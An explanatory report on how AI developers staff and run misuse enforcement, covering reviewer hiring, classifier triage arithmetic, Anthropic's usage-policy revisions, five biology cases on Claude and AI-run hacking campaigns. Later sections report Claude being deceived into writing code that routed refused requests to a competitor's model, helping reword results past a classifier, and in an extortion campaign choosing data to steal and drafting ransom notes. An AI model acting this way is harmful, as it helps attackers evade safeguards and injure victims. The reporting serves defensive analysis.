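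Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar independently tracked 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights standards (*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, 2026). Within a month, Facebook or the users themselves had taken down 132 of them. The group reported the other 100, and Facebook removed three. Facebook removed 13 more after appeals, which left 84 online, or 36% of the sample.

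Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that the system may have closed cases automatically at a deadline, but could not confirm this. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the posts deliberately, so the results do not give a general error rate. Zuckerberg had also announced looser moderation in January 2025, which may explain some of the refusals. But if the system did close cases automatically, Facebook controlled its backlog by rejecting reports that nobody had assessed, and a short queue would be poor evidence that enforcement was keeping up.

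### Where the comparison holds for AI developers

An AI developer could probably expand its capacity for simple, high-volume work such as spam or routine appeals as Facebook did, by paying vendors and training people for a few weeks. Like Facebook, it would have more trouble with specialised skills. Facebook's total of 10,000 safety staff in January 2018 was a poor guide to its capacity in Burmese, and 1,000 new general reviewers would do little to clear a queue of biology flags. A developer should therefore plan staffing separately for each kind of harm.

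Meta's switch to AI is harder for AI developers to copy. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta's language models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta had years of such decisions, while an AI developer whose model has just gained a dangerous capability has few or none. Facebook's older automation also relied heavily on recognizing repeated content. In 2018, Bickert said that once the company knew of a piece of terrorist content, it removed 83% of later copies within an hour of upload. A conversation about growing a pathogen is usually new text, with no earlier copy to match.

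Facebook also had help from users who reported posts, activists in Yangon who sent warnings, and journalists who could search the site for what the company had missed. A conversation with a chatbot normally has no other human participant who might complain. If the classifier misses misuse, the developer may not find out until someone is hurt. Classifiers are therefore more important for AI developers than they were for Facebook, and adding reviewers does less to make up for a weak classifier.

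Hate speech was so common that a new moderator could see hundreds of examples in their first week, but serious attempts to build a biological weapon are rare, so an AI developer's enforcement analysts get little practice at recognising them. Cases that unfold over weeks also take longer to judge than a single post. Analysts need expertise, such as virology, that they can't learn in the two weeks it can take to train someone to apply a rule about slurs.

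AI developers also have a much smaller supply of qualified people to hire from. They need people who understand weapons or advanced hacking, and far fewer people have that knowledge than speak Burmese. Even Facebook had only a small group of specialists. In January 2018, just over 180 people there worked mainly on counterterrorism, including former prosecutors and academics.

An AI developer chooses when to release its model, so it can recruit staff first. Facebook lacked this advantage in Myanmar, where phone companies and the government largely determined when people came online. How much time a developer needs depends on the job. OpenAI's delay of several weeks before Astra would have been long enough to train a class of general moderators, while Facebook needed about five months to add 40 Burmese speakers.

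## How quickly specialist reviewers can be hired and trained

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising 32 jobs to help stop people from using AI to build weapons, from explosives to nuclear devices. The company told Axios that it already employed hundreds of people on safety, but several of the advertised jobs covered a single kind of harm that few people are qualified to judge.

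Ramp time is the time from approving a new post until the person hired works at full speed. Developers rarely publish it, but about six months is a reasonable guess for a specialist, based on job ads and some arithmetic. Engineers can change the software that selects what those specialists have to read in much less time than that.

### Who Anthropic wants to hire

Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) describes a role that combines jobs done by different people at many companies. Applicants need a background in cybersecurity, such as knowledge of attack techniques or malware analysis. They must also have reviewed content or investigated abuse "at volume", be able to analyse data with code, and have practice writing prompts that make an AI model review content. Once hired, they judge flagged accounts, escalate unclear cases, tell policy staff about gaps in the rules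 and report the classifiers' mistakes to engineers. They may have to work on urgent cases at weekends and on holidays.

The weapons posts follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* post requires a nuclear-related degree or experience, a background in trust and safety (the industry's name for work against abuse on online services) and at least five years' experience. The biology post has similar requirements, and Anthropic describes its central task as making "fast, well-reasoned calls" about whether a user is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt at harm. The company has also advertised for threat intelligence investigators, preferably with deep expertise in chemical defence or biodefence.

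Thousands of people understand nuclear engineering and thousands have moderated content, but very few people have both qualifications. Anthropic could widen the field by dropping one requirement, and its job ads encourage people to apply without meeting every qualification. If it has to choose, it should probably keep the scientific requirement, because the science takes far longer to learn than a usage policy.

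The pay reflects the shortage. The nuclear post and Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) both offer $245,000 to $285,000 a year, at least 20 times what Accenture's reviewers of Burmese posts earned. The cyber post offers $285,000 to $330,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* mentions "mid-six-figure salaries". That is too high for these analysts but closer to the $295,000 to $445,000 that Axios listed for an OpenAI research job on biological and chemical risks.

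Pay for cyber analysts seems to have risen quickly. An earlier version of the job, Anthropic's *Analyst, Safeguards (Cyber Harms)*, offered $220,000 to $255,000 in 2025, and both ends of the range rose by about 30% in a year. Competition for staff could explain the increase, but the newer post may also be more senior.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company names the exact harm in each job title to help find the right candidates. Hiring for a single harm also makes staff harder to reassign. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Cybersecurity Engineer, Safeguards* described one team that covered hacking, CBRN weapons and other dangerous technologies. A year later, the company was recruiting separate analysts for nuclear and chemical harms. If biology flags double overnight, a nuclear analyst can help with the simple ones but may be no better than a general moderator at the difficult ones.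 The cyber post is a partial exception because Anthropic warns applicants that the work may later expand to other areas.

### How long the jobs stay advertised

Ads for similar jobs have appeared repeatedly since early 2025:

- February 2025: Anthropic's *Safeguards Senior Analyst, Bio Harms* was online.
- 13 August 2025: a job board took down the earlier cyber analyst post.
- September 2025: Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)*, which emphasised biodefence, was online.
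- 7 March 2026: Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (2026) offered a similar job on the same team.
- 30 March 2026: Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* was online. Anthropic was still advertising the job on 14 May, and the listing had closed by 29 May.
- 10 July 2026: Anthropic published the new cyber post, which it updated on 21 August.
- 12 July 2026: the chemical and explosives post appeared on a job board.

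Anthropic's repeated job ads over a year and a half show that it kept wanting more biology specialists, but not that it was unable to hire them. A company that hires a new investigator every few months will keep advertising even if it fills each post in three weeks, and one ad can lead to several hires.

The dates of individual ads are a little more useful. The safety evaluations and cyber posts were each open for at least six weeks, and the nuclear post was still on Effective Altruism's job board four weeks after it went up. But these figures do not show when anyone accepted an offer. A company may close an ad because it has enough applicants, has changed its plans, or wants to rewrite the description. Job boards may keep copies of ads after the employer has stopped recruiting.

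Even a reliable closing date would leave out much of the ramp time, because the new analyst must still start work and learn the job. To measure the whole period, a developer would need to record when a manager approved each post, when a candidate accepted it, when that person started, and when they first handled a normal caseload without supervision. Anthropic's recruitment system already gives each vacancy its own number, so the company could probably tell a hard-to-fill job from a second opening with the same title.

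### From approval to full speed

The table below splits the time needed to hire and train reviewers into stages. The durations are assumptions, but two have some support. The lower figure for advertising and interviews matches the six weeks that Anthropic kept at least two of its job ads open, and the lower figure for training matches the 80 hours that Facebook gave new moderators in 2018.

| Stage | Assumed time |
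|---|---|
| Approve the post and write the ad | 1–2 weeks |
| Advertise, interview and make an offer | 6–12 weeks |
| Background checks and notice at the old job | 4–8 weeks |
| Training in the usage policy and review tools | 2–4 weeks |
| Supervised cases until the analyst reaches full speed | 4–8 weeks |
| **Total** | **17–34 weeks** |

The middle of that range is about six months, but some hires would take longer. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it cannot do so for every role and candidate. A US security clearance can add months, and a company cannot get one for an employee without a government sponsor. Anthropic doesn't list a clearance among the requirements for the cyber post, which makes sense because analysts mainly need to read the company's own data. A clearance would matter more for an investigator who has to discuss classified threats with officials.

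A developer can shorten the early stages by paying recruiters, interviewing candidates within days and compensating people for leaving a job early. It can also borrow staff from its own research teams, who are already under contract and may know the subject. Axios notes that talent in these fields is moving to private companies instead of government. Fast recruitment by AI developers could therefore leave fewer experts at the agencies that developers need to call when they find a dangerous user.

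The last stage is harder to speed up because analysts learn from real cases, which are rare. An analyst who reviews 36 flags a day sees a real case about once every three days if 1% of flags are real, and five or six a day if 15% are. A better filter would therefore shorten training as well as the queue.

Training also takes time from experienced staff. Suppose each trainee needs a quarter of an experienced analyst's day. Adding eight trainees to a team of ten would take up two analysts' time, so the team would review a fifth fewer flags until the trainees could handle cases themselves. If a developer starts hiring only after a surge begins, its backlog will grow faster until the new reviewers are trained.

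### OpenAI's small review team

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" at OpenAI that reads flagged conversations and cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI says the small team that reviews threats against others is trained in its usage policies. That training would prepare someone to recognise a threat of violence, but not necessarily to assess a laboratory protocol.

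A team that cannot read everything has to choose which harms to look for. In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said it used human investigators to monitor specific services for specific categories of harm, such as fraud. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but investigators assigned to known categories can miss a new kind of harm.

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some users were becoming delusional or suicidal. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but they were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. By late November, OpenAI had begun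 to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died.

A shortage of staff does not fully explain the delay, because OpenAI had hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's launch. It also seems to have had usable technology. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the chats of a man named Brooks, who had spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion (Fortune, 2025). Adler concluded that classifiers could detect the problem but that their results did not feed into the company's safety process. More reviewers would not have helped Brooks unless OpenAI had sent them conversations like his.

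When OpenAI did look, there were far too many possible cases for people to review. In a sample of conversations taken after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Reviewing each of them once a week, at 36 reviews per analyst per day, would take more than 2,200 analysts on shift every day for this problem alone.

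OpenAI made most of its progress by changing the product. In August, it released a default model, GPT-5, that pushed back against delusions, and an update in October helped the model recognise distress. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents. The same approach works for some kinds of misuse, since analysts have less to do when a model reliably refuses a request, but it works less well for dual-use requests.

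### How many analysts a service needs

A variation on the earlier triage example shows how staffing depends on software. The hypothetical service still handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier still wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, but it now catches 95 of the dangerous ones. The classifier therefore produces about 10,095 flags a day, and less than 1% of them are correct.

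Specialists need more time per flag than the five minutes in the earlier example. If each one reviews 36 flags a day, or one every 13 minutes, the service needs 281 specialists on shift.

A second automated filter that keeps 95% of the real flags and discards 95% of the false ones would leave about 90 real flags and 500 false ones. The service would need 17 people on shift to review these 590 flags, 15% of which would be real.

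To have 17 people on shift seven days a week, the company must employ about 24 people who each work five days, or 27 if leave and training take up a tenth of their time. If those 27 earned the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for nuclear and chemical analysts, their salaries would total about $7.2 million a year. Without the second filter, the company would need about 438 employees, with salaries of about $116 million a year. If a quarter of the 27 left each year and each replacement took six months to reach full speed, the team would be short three or four people at any time.

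Suppose the company has only 10 people on shift when it releases the model. They review 360 flags a day, so the backlog grows by 230 a day and reaches 41,400 after a six-month ramp. About 6,300 of those flags are real. If analysts work through the queue in order, a flag that arrives at the end of the six months waits nearly four months for review.

Even with 17 people, the team would take about five years to clear the backlog, because it can review 612 flags a day, only 22 more than arrive. Clearing the backlog in 30 days would require 55 people on shift. A company that starts late will therefore hire too few people if it calculates its staffing from the daily number of flags.

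The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Flags a day after both filters | People needed on shift |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 590 | 17 |
| First classifier catches 99% of dangerous conversations, not 95% | 594 | 17 |
| Twice as many dangerous conversations | 680 | 19 |
| Twice as many harmless conversations | 1,090 | 31 |
| First classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of conversations, not 0.1% | 340 | 10 |
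| Second filter discards 98% of false flags, not 95% | 290 | 9 |
| Analysts review 72 flags a day, not 36 | 590 | 9 |

False flags affect staffing most because they make up 85% of what analysts read. Doubling the number of harmless conversations would require 14 more people, compared with only two more if the number of dangerous ones doubled. A popular new model could therefore overwhelm reviewers even if it attracted no additional attackers. Misuse would have to rise a great deal to have a similar effect. If dangerous conversations rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, the service would need 39 people in total.

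Halving the first classifier's false flags would let the original 10 people keep up, while halving the ramp time to three months would still leave a backlog of 20,700. An analyst who helps engineers fix a classifier may therefore do more to limit the backlog than one who spends the same time on the queue. If one of the 10 did this for three weeks and the engineers then halved the false flags, the backlog would stop growing at about 5,600.

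A stricter second filter that discarded 98% of false flags but kept only 85% of real ones would let eight people handle the queue. But the service would miss nine or ten additional dangerous conversations a day, or about 1,700 over six months.

Sorting the queue is safer than discarding more of it. If the second filter ranks flags by risk, the 10 analysts can read the top 360 each day and leave the other 230 in the queue. They will find most of the 90 real cases if the ranking is good, and they can return to an unread flag if a later one on the same account makes it look more serious.

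### Could AI reviewers replace the analysts?

The second filter in the example is in effect an AI reviewer, and it cuts the number of people needed on shift from 281 to 17. Developers already use AI this way, as in OpenAI's two-tier checks, and Anthropic expects its biology analysts to design automated enforcement systems. An AI reviewer can read weeks of a user's conversations in seconds and may answer virology questions more accurately than most of the people a developer could hire. It could also summarise cases for human analysts. If that doubled their speed, only nine people would be needed on shift instead of 17.

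AI could also produce a decision on each of the last 590 flags, but it would be difficult to find out how often those decisions were wrong.

In the example, the second filter discards about 9,500 false flags and five real ones a day. Analysts who check a random 1% of them read 95 a day, almost three people's work, and find a wrongly discarded case about once every three weeks. If attackers learn a trick that makes the filter miss four times as many real cases, the analysts find one about every five days, and it could take them weeks to be sure that the filter is missing more.

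Engineers can test the filter faster by planting conversations they know are dangerous. If the share it catches fell from 95% to 80%, a test with 200 planted conversations would immediately show about 40 misses instead of 10. But somebody has to write those conversations, and they only cover methods of misuse the writers have thought of.

The two automated stages may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, so a second stage that also uses Claude might misclassify the same conversations, such as a security researcher's legitimate work that looks malicious. If the second stage discarded 80% of the false flags instead of 95%, about 2,090 flags would remain, and the service would need 59 people on shift rather than 17. Developers could reduce this risk by using a different model for the second stage or by giving that stage information the first one lacks,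 such as the account's history.

Automated bans also create work when users appeal. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took five minutes to review, 23 people would have to work on them every day. An AI system could review appeals too, but if it tended to make the same mistakes as the system that issued the bans, it would uphold many of the wrong ones.

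With AI reviewers, a service may therefore need dozens of specialists instead of hundreds, but it still needs them when a model gains a new capability, to decide what dangerous use looks like, label examples and check the AI reviewers' first decisions. Anthropic's safety evaluations analysts do related work before launches, testing new models and reporting unexpected changes in behaviour. If a developer waits until after launch to recruit specialists, nobody on its staff will be qualified to check the AI reviewers' decisions during the first months after launch.

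## Biological research on Claude: from written rule to ban

Anthropic's usage policy did not mention biological weapons by name until September 2025. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned the design, marketing and use of weapons and "dangerous materials" in general, and the *Usage Policy* (2024) made only small changes to that wording. Under either version, an analyst could have banned someone who was openly building a biological weapon, but the wording gave little help with a trained virologist whose requests looked like ordinary research. Anthropic found several users like that in 2026.

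### What the written rules say

On 15 August 2025, Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy, which took effect on 15 September. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the weapons clause on its page *Anthropic Usage Policy*. The clause prohibits developing biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or their precursors, including modifying them to evade detection or medical treatment.

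Users could easily have missed this change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the company's summary of the revision, covers hacking, politics, policing and consumer products but not weapons. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, a news article, revealed the change by comparing the old and new texts. The omission probably did little harm, because the general ban on weapons already covered biological ones.

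Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against CBRN misuse in May 2025, about four months before the new clause took effect. A developer with a broad ban on weapons can start blocking biological requests immediately and clarify the rule later. Giving users notice matters more when a revision prohibits something they were allowed to do before.

The next revision, which is the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, may have done that. It took effect on 12 November 2026, 35 days after the company announced it, and adds a ban on modifying, designing or testing biological agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as how deadly they are or how easily they spread. The clause does not mention weapons or the user's purpose. Read literally, it covers a vaccine researcher who weakens a virus, since that also adjusts how dangerous the virus is. The policy's section on hacking exempts authorised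 security research, but the weapons section has no such exemption for medicine. Life scientists can instead apply to a verification programme that adjusts the automatic safeguards for approved users. It is unclear from the policy whether approval also permits work that the clause forbids.

Anthropic also lowered the standard for acting on an account. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions. In 2025, Anthropic could restrict users if it "learned" that they had broken the rules, and now it can do so if it "suspects" that they may have. The new version also adds warnings and partial limits as possible responses, and states that a blocked reply is not in itself evidence of a violation. The lower standard is a large change in dual-use biology, because analysts often have grounds for suspicion but rarely have proof.

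Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they draw on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including weapons development. If the biological clause was a response to the cases below, most of which date from May, Anthropic took about six months to adopt a binding rule.

OpenAI writes much shorter rules. In October 2025, it replaced the separate policies for its products with a single set. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 3 October gives an effective date of 29 October, so users had at least 26 days' notice. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), covers the whole subject in one line, prohibiting "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). The wording was even shorter in January 2024, when OpenAI told users not to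 "develop or use weapons". According to eeDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, a spokesperson said at the time that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply.

A one-line ban rarely needs revising, and reviewers can apply it to a new threat the day they discover it. But a virologist cannot tell from it whether a particular experiment is allowed, because the detail is in internal guidance such as OpenAI's traffic-light scheme. Anthropic's longer text gives scientists more guidance. It also creates obligations for businesses that build products on Claude. Cornelißen (2026) warns them in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that customers and lawyers can now use the explicit wording against them.

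### From the rule to the classifier

Before engineers can train a classifier on the rule, someone has to decide which biological agents, kinds of help and users matter most. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes how the company works with outside experts on threat models, which set out who might cause harm and how. Anthropic has also set capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons production, and a model that crosses one must have certain safeguards before release.

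Suppose the main danger in the threat model is a novice trying to copy a known weapon. Policy staff could then sort sample requests, allowing a question about how vaccines work and prohibiting a request for help producing a known weapon. A grant application about why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another is harder to sort, so specialists would have to write down which details make it acceptable. Reviewers could use the document as guidance, and engineers could train the classifier on its examples and many variations of them.

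If the specialists later change what the rule prohibits, reviewers can read the new guidance the same day. The engineers need longer, because they have to relabel examples, retrain the classifier and check that it has not started blocking ordinary biology.

Anthropic's classifier was first based on a similar threat model. Tests of Anthropic's 2025 models showed that they were well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous research, so the safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic could not give the same assurance about its newer models, and it launched some of them, notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use questions.

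### The five cases

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Anthropic believed it was the first AI company to publish such evidence. All five cases involved trained researchers, whom the narrower classifier was not designed to stop.

| Case | Research | Claude model | Did the classifier block it? | How Anthropic found it | Ground for the ban |
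|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application to alter chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Not given | Yes | A blocked request led to an investigation | Not specified, but the platform evaded regional limits |
| 2 | How avian influenza adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | No, these models had weaker safeguards | Not given | Not specified, but the user was in an unsupported region |
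| 3 | Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | No | Not given | Not specified, but the account was a reseller relay |
| 4 | Venom toxins as a basis for painkillers and other drugs | Not given | Mostly not | Not given | Evading regional limits |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not given | Mostly not | Not given | Breaking the regional access policy |

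Anthropic explained how it first noticed the chikungunya case, but not the others. At least four of the five cases date from May 2026, so one investigation may have led to the others, but the company did not say so. Other developers would benefit from knowing how each case was found, because detection by software is easier to repeat than a discovery an investigator makes while looking for something else.

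### Blocked users went to other models

The blocked request about the chikungunya grant led Anthropic to the covert platform for life scientists. The platform's operators considered these customers sensitive to blocks, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the later code for the fallback because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

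Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and the research continued. Claude later helped edit documents about the results. The documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of biological function, although the original proposal had been to make the virus more harmful. The classifier had detected that proposal, but it was apparently less effective once the researchers had results and described them differently.

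The avian influenza researcher kept using Claude, but only its weakest class of models. Over several weeks, the researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages about study design, data analysis and which experiments to do first. The work was at an early stage, though the group probably had physical access to the virus. The researcher started with Sonnet 4 and moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired the older model. Anthropic says its classifiers would have blocked this content on its stronger models.

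Anthropic counts this as a success because the researcher got mostly clerical help and much less uplift than a frontier model would have given. That seems fair, although the company was assessing its own product. The protection will weaken as small, cheap models improve, so Anthropic will have to keep checking whether its least guarded models have become capable enough to need the stricter classifier.

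The chikungunya scientists' use of a competitor's model is a bigger problem, because Anthropic could not see what help they received there. If that model was as capable as Claude, blocking them did little to slow their work. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected. This is the only remedy available to a developer in this position, and it works only if those companies act on the warning.

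### Why the classifier let toxin research through

Cases 1 and 3 both involved grant applications about viruses, but the classifier blocked only the chikungunya proposal, which aimed to make the virus more harmful. The orthopoxvirus proposal aimed to find a gene whose removal would weaken the virus, and Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. But a scientist who knows which gene makes a virus dangerous can also use that knowledge to preserve and strengthen the gene's function. The classifier responded to the stated aim, which is the easiest part of an application for a dishonest applicant to change.

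The two toxin projects also went ahead largely without interruption. Anthropic wrote that this was "by design", because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds. The venom project had an explicit medical goal, but it also covered molecules that cause paralysis, some of them derived from toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

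Anthropic could widen the classifier to cover toxins, but many legitimate scientists study them. Several countries tried to weaponize botulinum toxin, which doctors now use in tiny doses to treat migraines. The CIA once stockpiled saxitoxin, a poison from algae, for suicide and assassination, and neuroscientists use it to study how nerves send signals. A classifier that blocked all detailed work on these substances would mostly block medical work.

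Anthropic has already accepted some of this drawback on Fable 5. The five cases cannot show whether the wider safeguards work, because none of the scientists used that model. Anthropic launched it in June 2026, after most of the cases had come to light in May.

### Banning users without proving intent

Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It did not accuse the scientists of building weapons, and it wrote of all five cases that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

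The regional rule is much easier to enforce than the weapons rule. An analyst can use account and network records to establish that a user is in an unsupported country, without understanding the biology, and the ban stands even if the research turns out to be harmless. A developer can therefore expand this kind of enforcement quickly, with general staff and software. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic clarified the rule in November 2026 by spelling out who is excluded because of their location or their company's ownership.

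However, the rule only applies to users in unsupported countries. If a university laboratory in a supported country had done the same toxin research, the classifier would still have allowed it, and Anthropic would have had no regional violation to act on. An analyst would have had to decide whether the research amounted to developing a weapon, or leave the account alone. All five published cases involved users who got around Anthropic's access rules, so they provide no evidence of how common such research is among ordinary customers or how well analysts judge it.

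Intent is hard to establish. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since a skilled one can present weapons research as medicine. Researchers may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so an honest answer from one of them would have misled an investigator.

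This argument is historically sound, but if a suspicious request counts against a scientist and an innocent-looking one may be a disguise, nothing in the conversation can clear them. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project, protecting unpublished results from rivals, or following a funder's confidentiality rules, and reading more of the chat would not necessarily show which.

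Publishing such cases also has risks. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) referred to "possible biological weapons development", which is close to Anthropic's own wording but which many readers would take as an accusation. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. This protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents outside biologists from checking whether Anthropic judged the research correctly.

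### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic chose the five cases to publish as examples. To get a broader picture, its investigators searched 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. They found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many fell into each group or how many led to bans.

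The result is a useful check on the case studies. Most of the 35 were not weapons projects, which suggests that a link to such an institution is weak evidence of dangerous work. The search probably missed some research, since the chikungunya platform had used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content.

Each of the 35 efforts a month can take a long time to assess. If each involved 3,000 messages and a specialist spent 30 seconds on each message, one effort would take 25 hours to read and all 35 would take 875 hours, or a month's work for five or six people. AI summaries could shorten this considerably, but someone trained in the relevant branch of biology would still have to make the final judgement.

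### Would checking the user work better?

Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot protect advanced biology from misuse. Alongside classifiers, it wants to store conversations, check users and their institutions, and offer the most sensitive capabilities only to approved users. It called this last measure, known as trusted access, "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities.

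The cases support the first half of this argument. Opus 5 helped with the orthopoxvirus application because the text looked acceptable, but the account looked suspicious. It was new, belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and had technical links to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Stored conversations also matter, because an analyst could recognise the avian influenza project only by reading weeks of messages together.

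The evidence that the proposed remedy would work is weaker. Checking institutions would not have settled whether to trust the avian influenza researcher, who worked in what Anthropic called "a credible institutional context" on perhaps the most worrying project of the five. Verification can confirm that someone is a virologist with a laboratory, but such people are also the most able to make a dangerous virus, and verification does not reveal what they plan to do. Approved users would therefore still need monitoring.

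Legitimate scientists would bear much of the burden. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 biologists use a service, and 10 of them are doing dangerous work. A check that caught nine of those 10 and wrongly stopped 2% of the other biologists would block about 200 legitimate scientists. If each needed two weeks to regain access, they would lose about 400 weeks in total. Students, small companies and researchers without a well-known employer would probably find it hardest to prove who they are. Scientists in unsupported countries could not qualify, even if they were working on a vaccine.

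Storing data also puts biologists' confidentiality at risk. Anthropic points out that researchers accidentally disclose secrets with defensive value, and that AI companies can now see things that governments cannot. It shared its findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities. A biologist with unpublished results or a pending patent might reasonably hesitate to use a service on those terms, even if the research is harmless.

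A developer can reduce the harm to wrongly suspected scientists by restricting suspected accounts instead of closing them, as OpenAI can with Astra, so that the scientists can still analyse data and write papers. Anthropic's November policy also allows partial limits. Under its own policy, OpenAI can exempt specific partners from some restrictions after reviewing each partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Individual review suits a few large laboratories but would be slow for thousands of applicants, and it needs the same scarce specialists who review flags.

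Anthropic is probably right that it needs to know more about its users before it gives them expert help with pathogens and toxins. It did not establish intent in any of the five cases, and without more information it would have to judge scientists on the wording of their requests. That uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about punishing them. Anthropic can refuse a sensitive capability to someone who has not yet qualified for it without finding them guilty of anything, but closing an account on suspicion comes close to a finding of guilt.

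Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing how many scientists apply to its verification programme, how long they wait, how many it rejects and how many rejections it later reverses.

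## Responding to AI-run hacking campaigns, 2025 to 2026

The suspicious biology projects on Claude ran for weeks, which gave investigators time to read the conversations and consult specialists. Hackers leave much less time. In one 2026 attack, criminals went from a single stolen token (data that lets software log in without a password) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

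Anthropic has published accounts of several campaigns in which attackers had Claude do much of the hacking. Only one account gives enough dates to work out how long the company took to respond. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice that campaign and another ten days to investigate it. Extra staff could have shortened the investigation, but they could not have started it before the campaign was detected.

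### The extortion campaign

In mid-2025, Anthropic found a criminal using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to break into organisations and steal their data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the attacks affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Claude helped decide what to steal, estimated how much each victim could pay and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

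In a summary of the report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it banned the accounts "as soon as we discovered this operation". It also gave partners and authorities technical indicators (traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that other security teams can search for). Staff added a new detection method and worked on a classifier for this kind of activity. The summary describes the classifier as developed, while the full report says development had begun. If it was unfinished, anyone copying the criminal's methods that month would have faced mostly the old safeguards.

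The dates are hard to reconcile. Anthropic published its findings on 27 August 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), and wrote that the 17 attacks had happened "in just the last month". However, it later said it had identified the campaign in June. Staff may have written the text well before publication, or the attacks may have continued after the first discovery.

Neither document mentions warning the victims. Victims would have learned of the attack when a ransom note appeared on their screens, but by then the criminal already had their data, and they had only 48 to 72 hours to pay.

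### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated systems raised an alert, and staff began investigating immediately. They found that a group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

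Anthropic published an announcement and a full report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a security flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

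More dates came out at a congressional hearing, whose transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told the committee that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Together, these sources give the following timeline:

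- **Around the start of September 2025:** the earliest likely date for the first confirmed attack.
- **Mid-September:** Anthropic detected the campaign.
- **The next ten days:** staff investigated, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities.
- **13 November:** Anthropic disclosed the campaign.
- **26 November:** three Republican chairmen asked the company to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).
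- **17 December:** Graham appeared before the committee.

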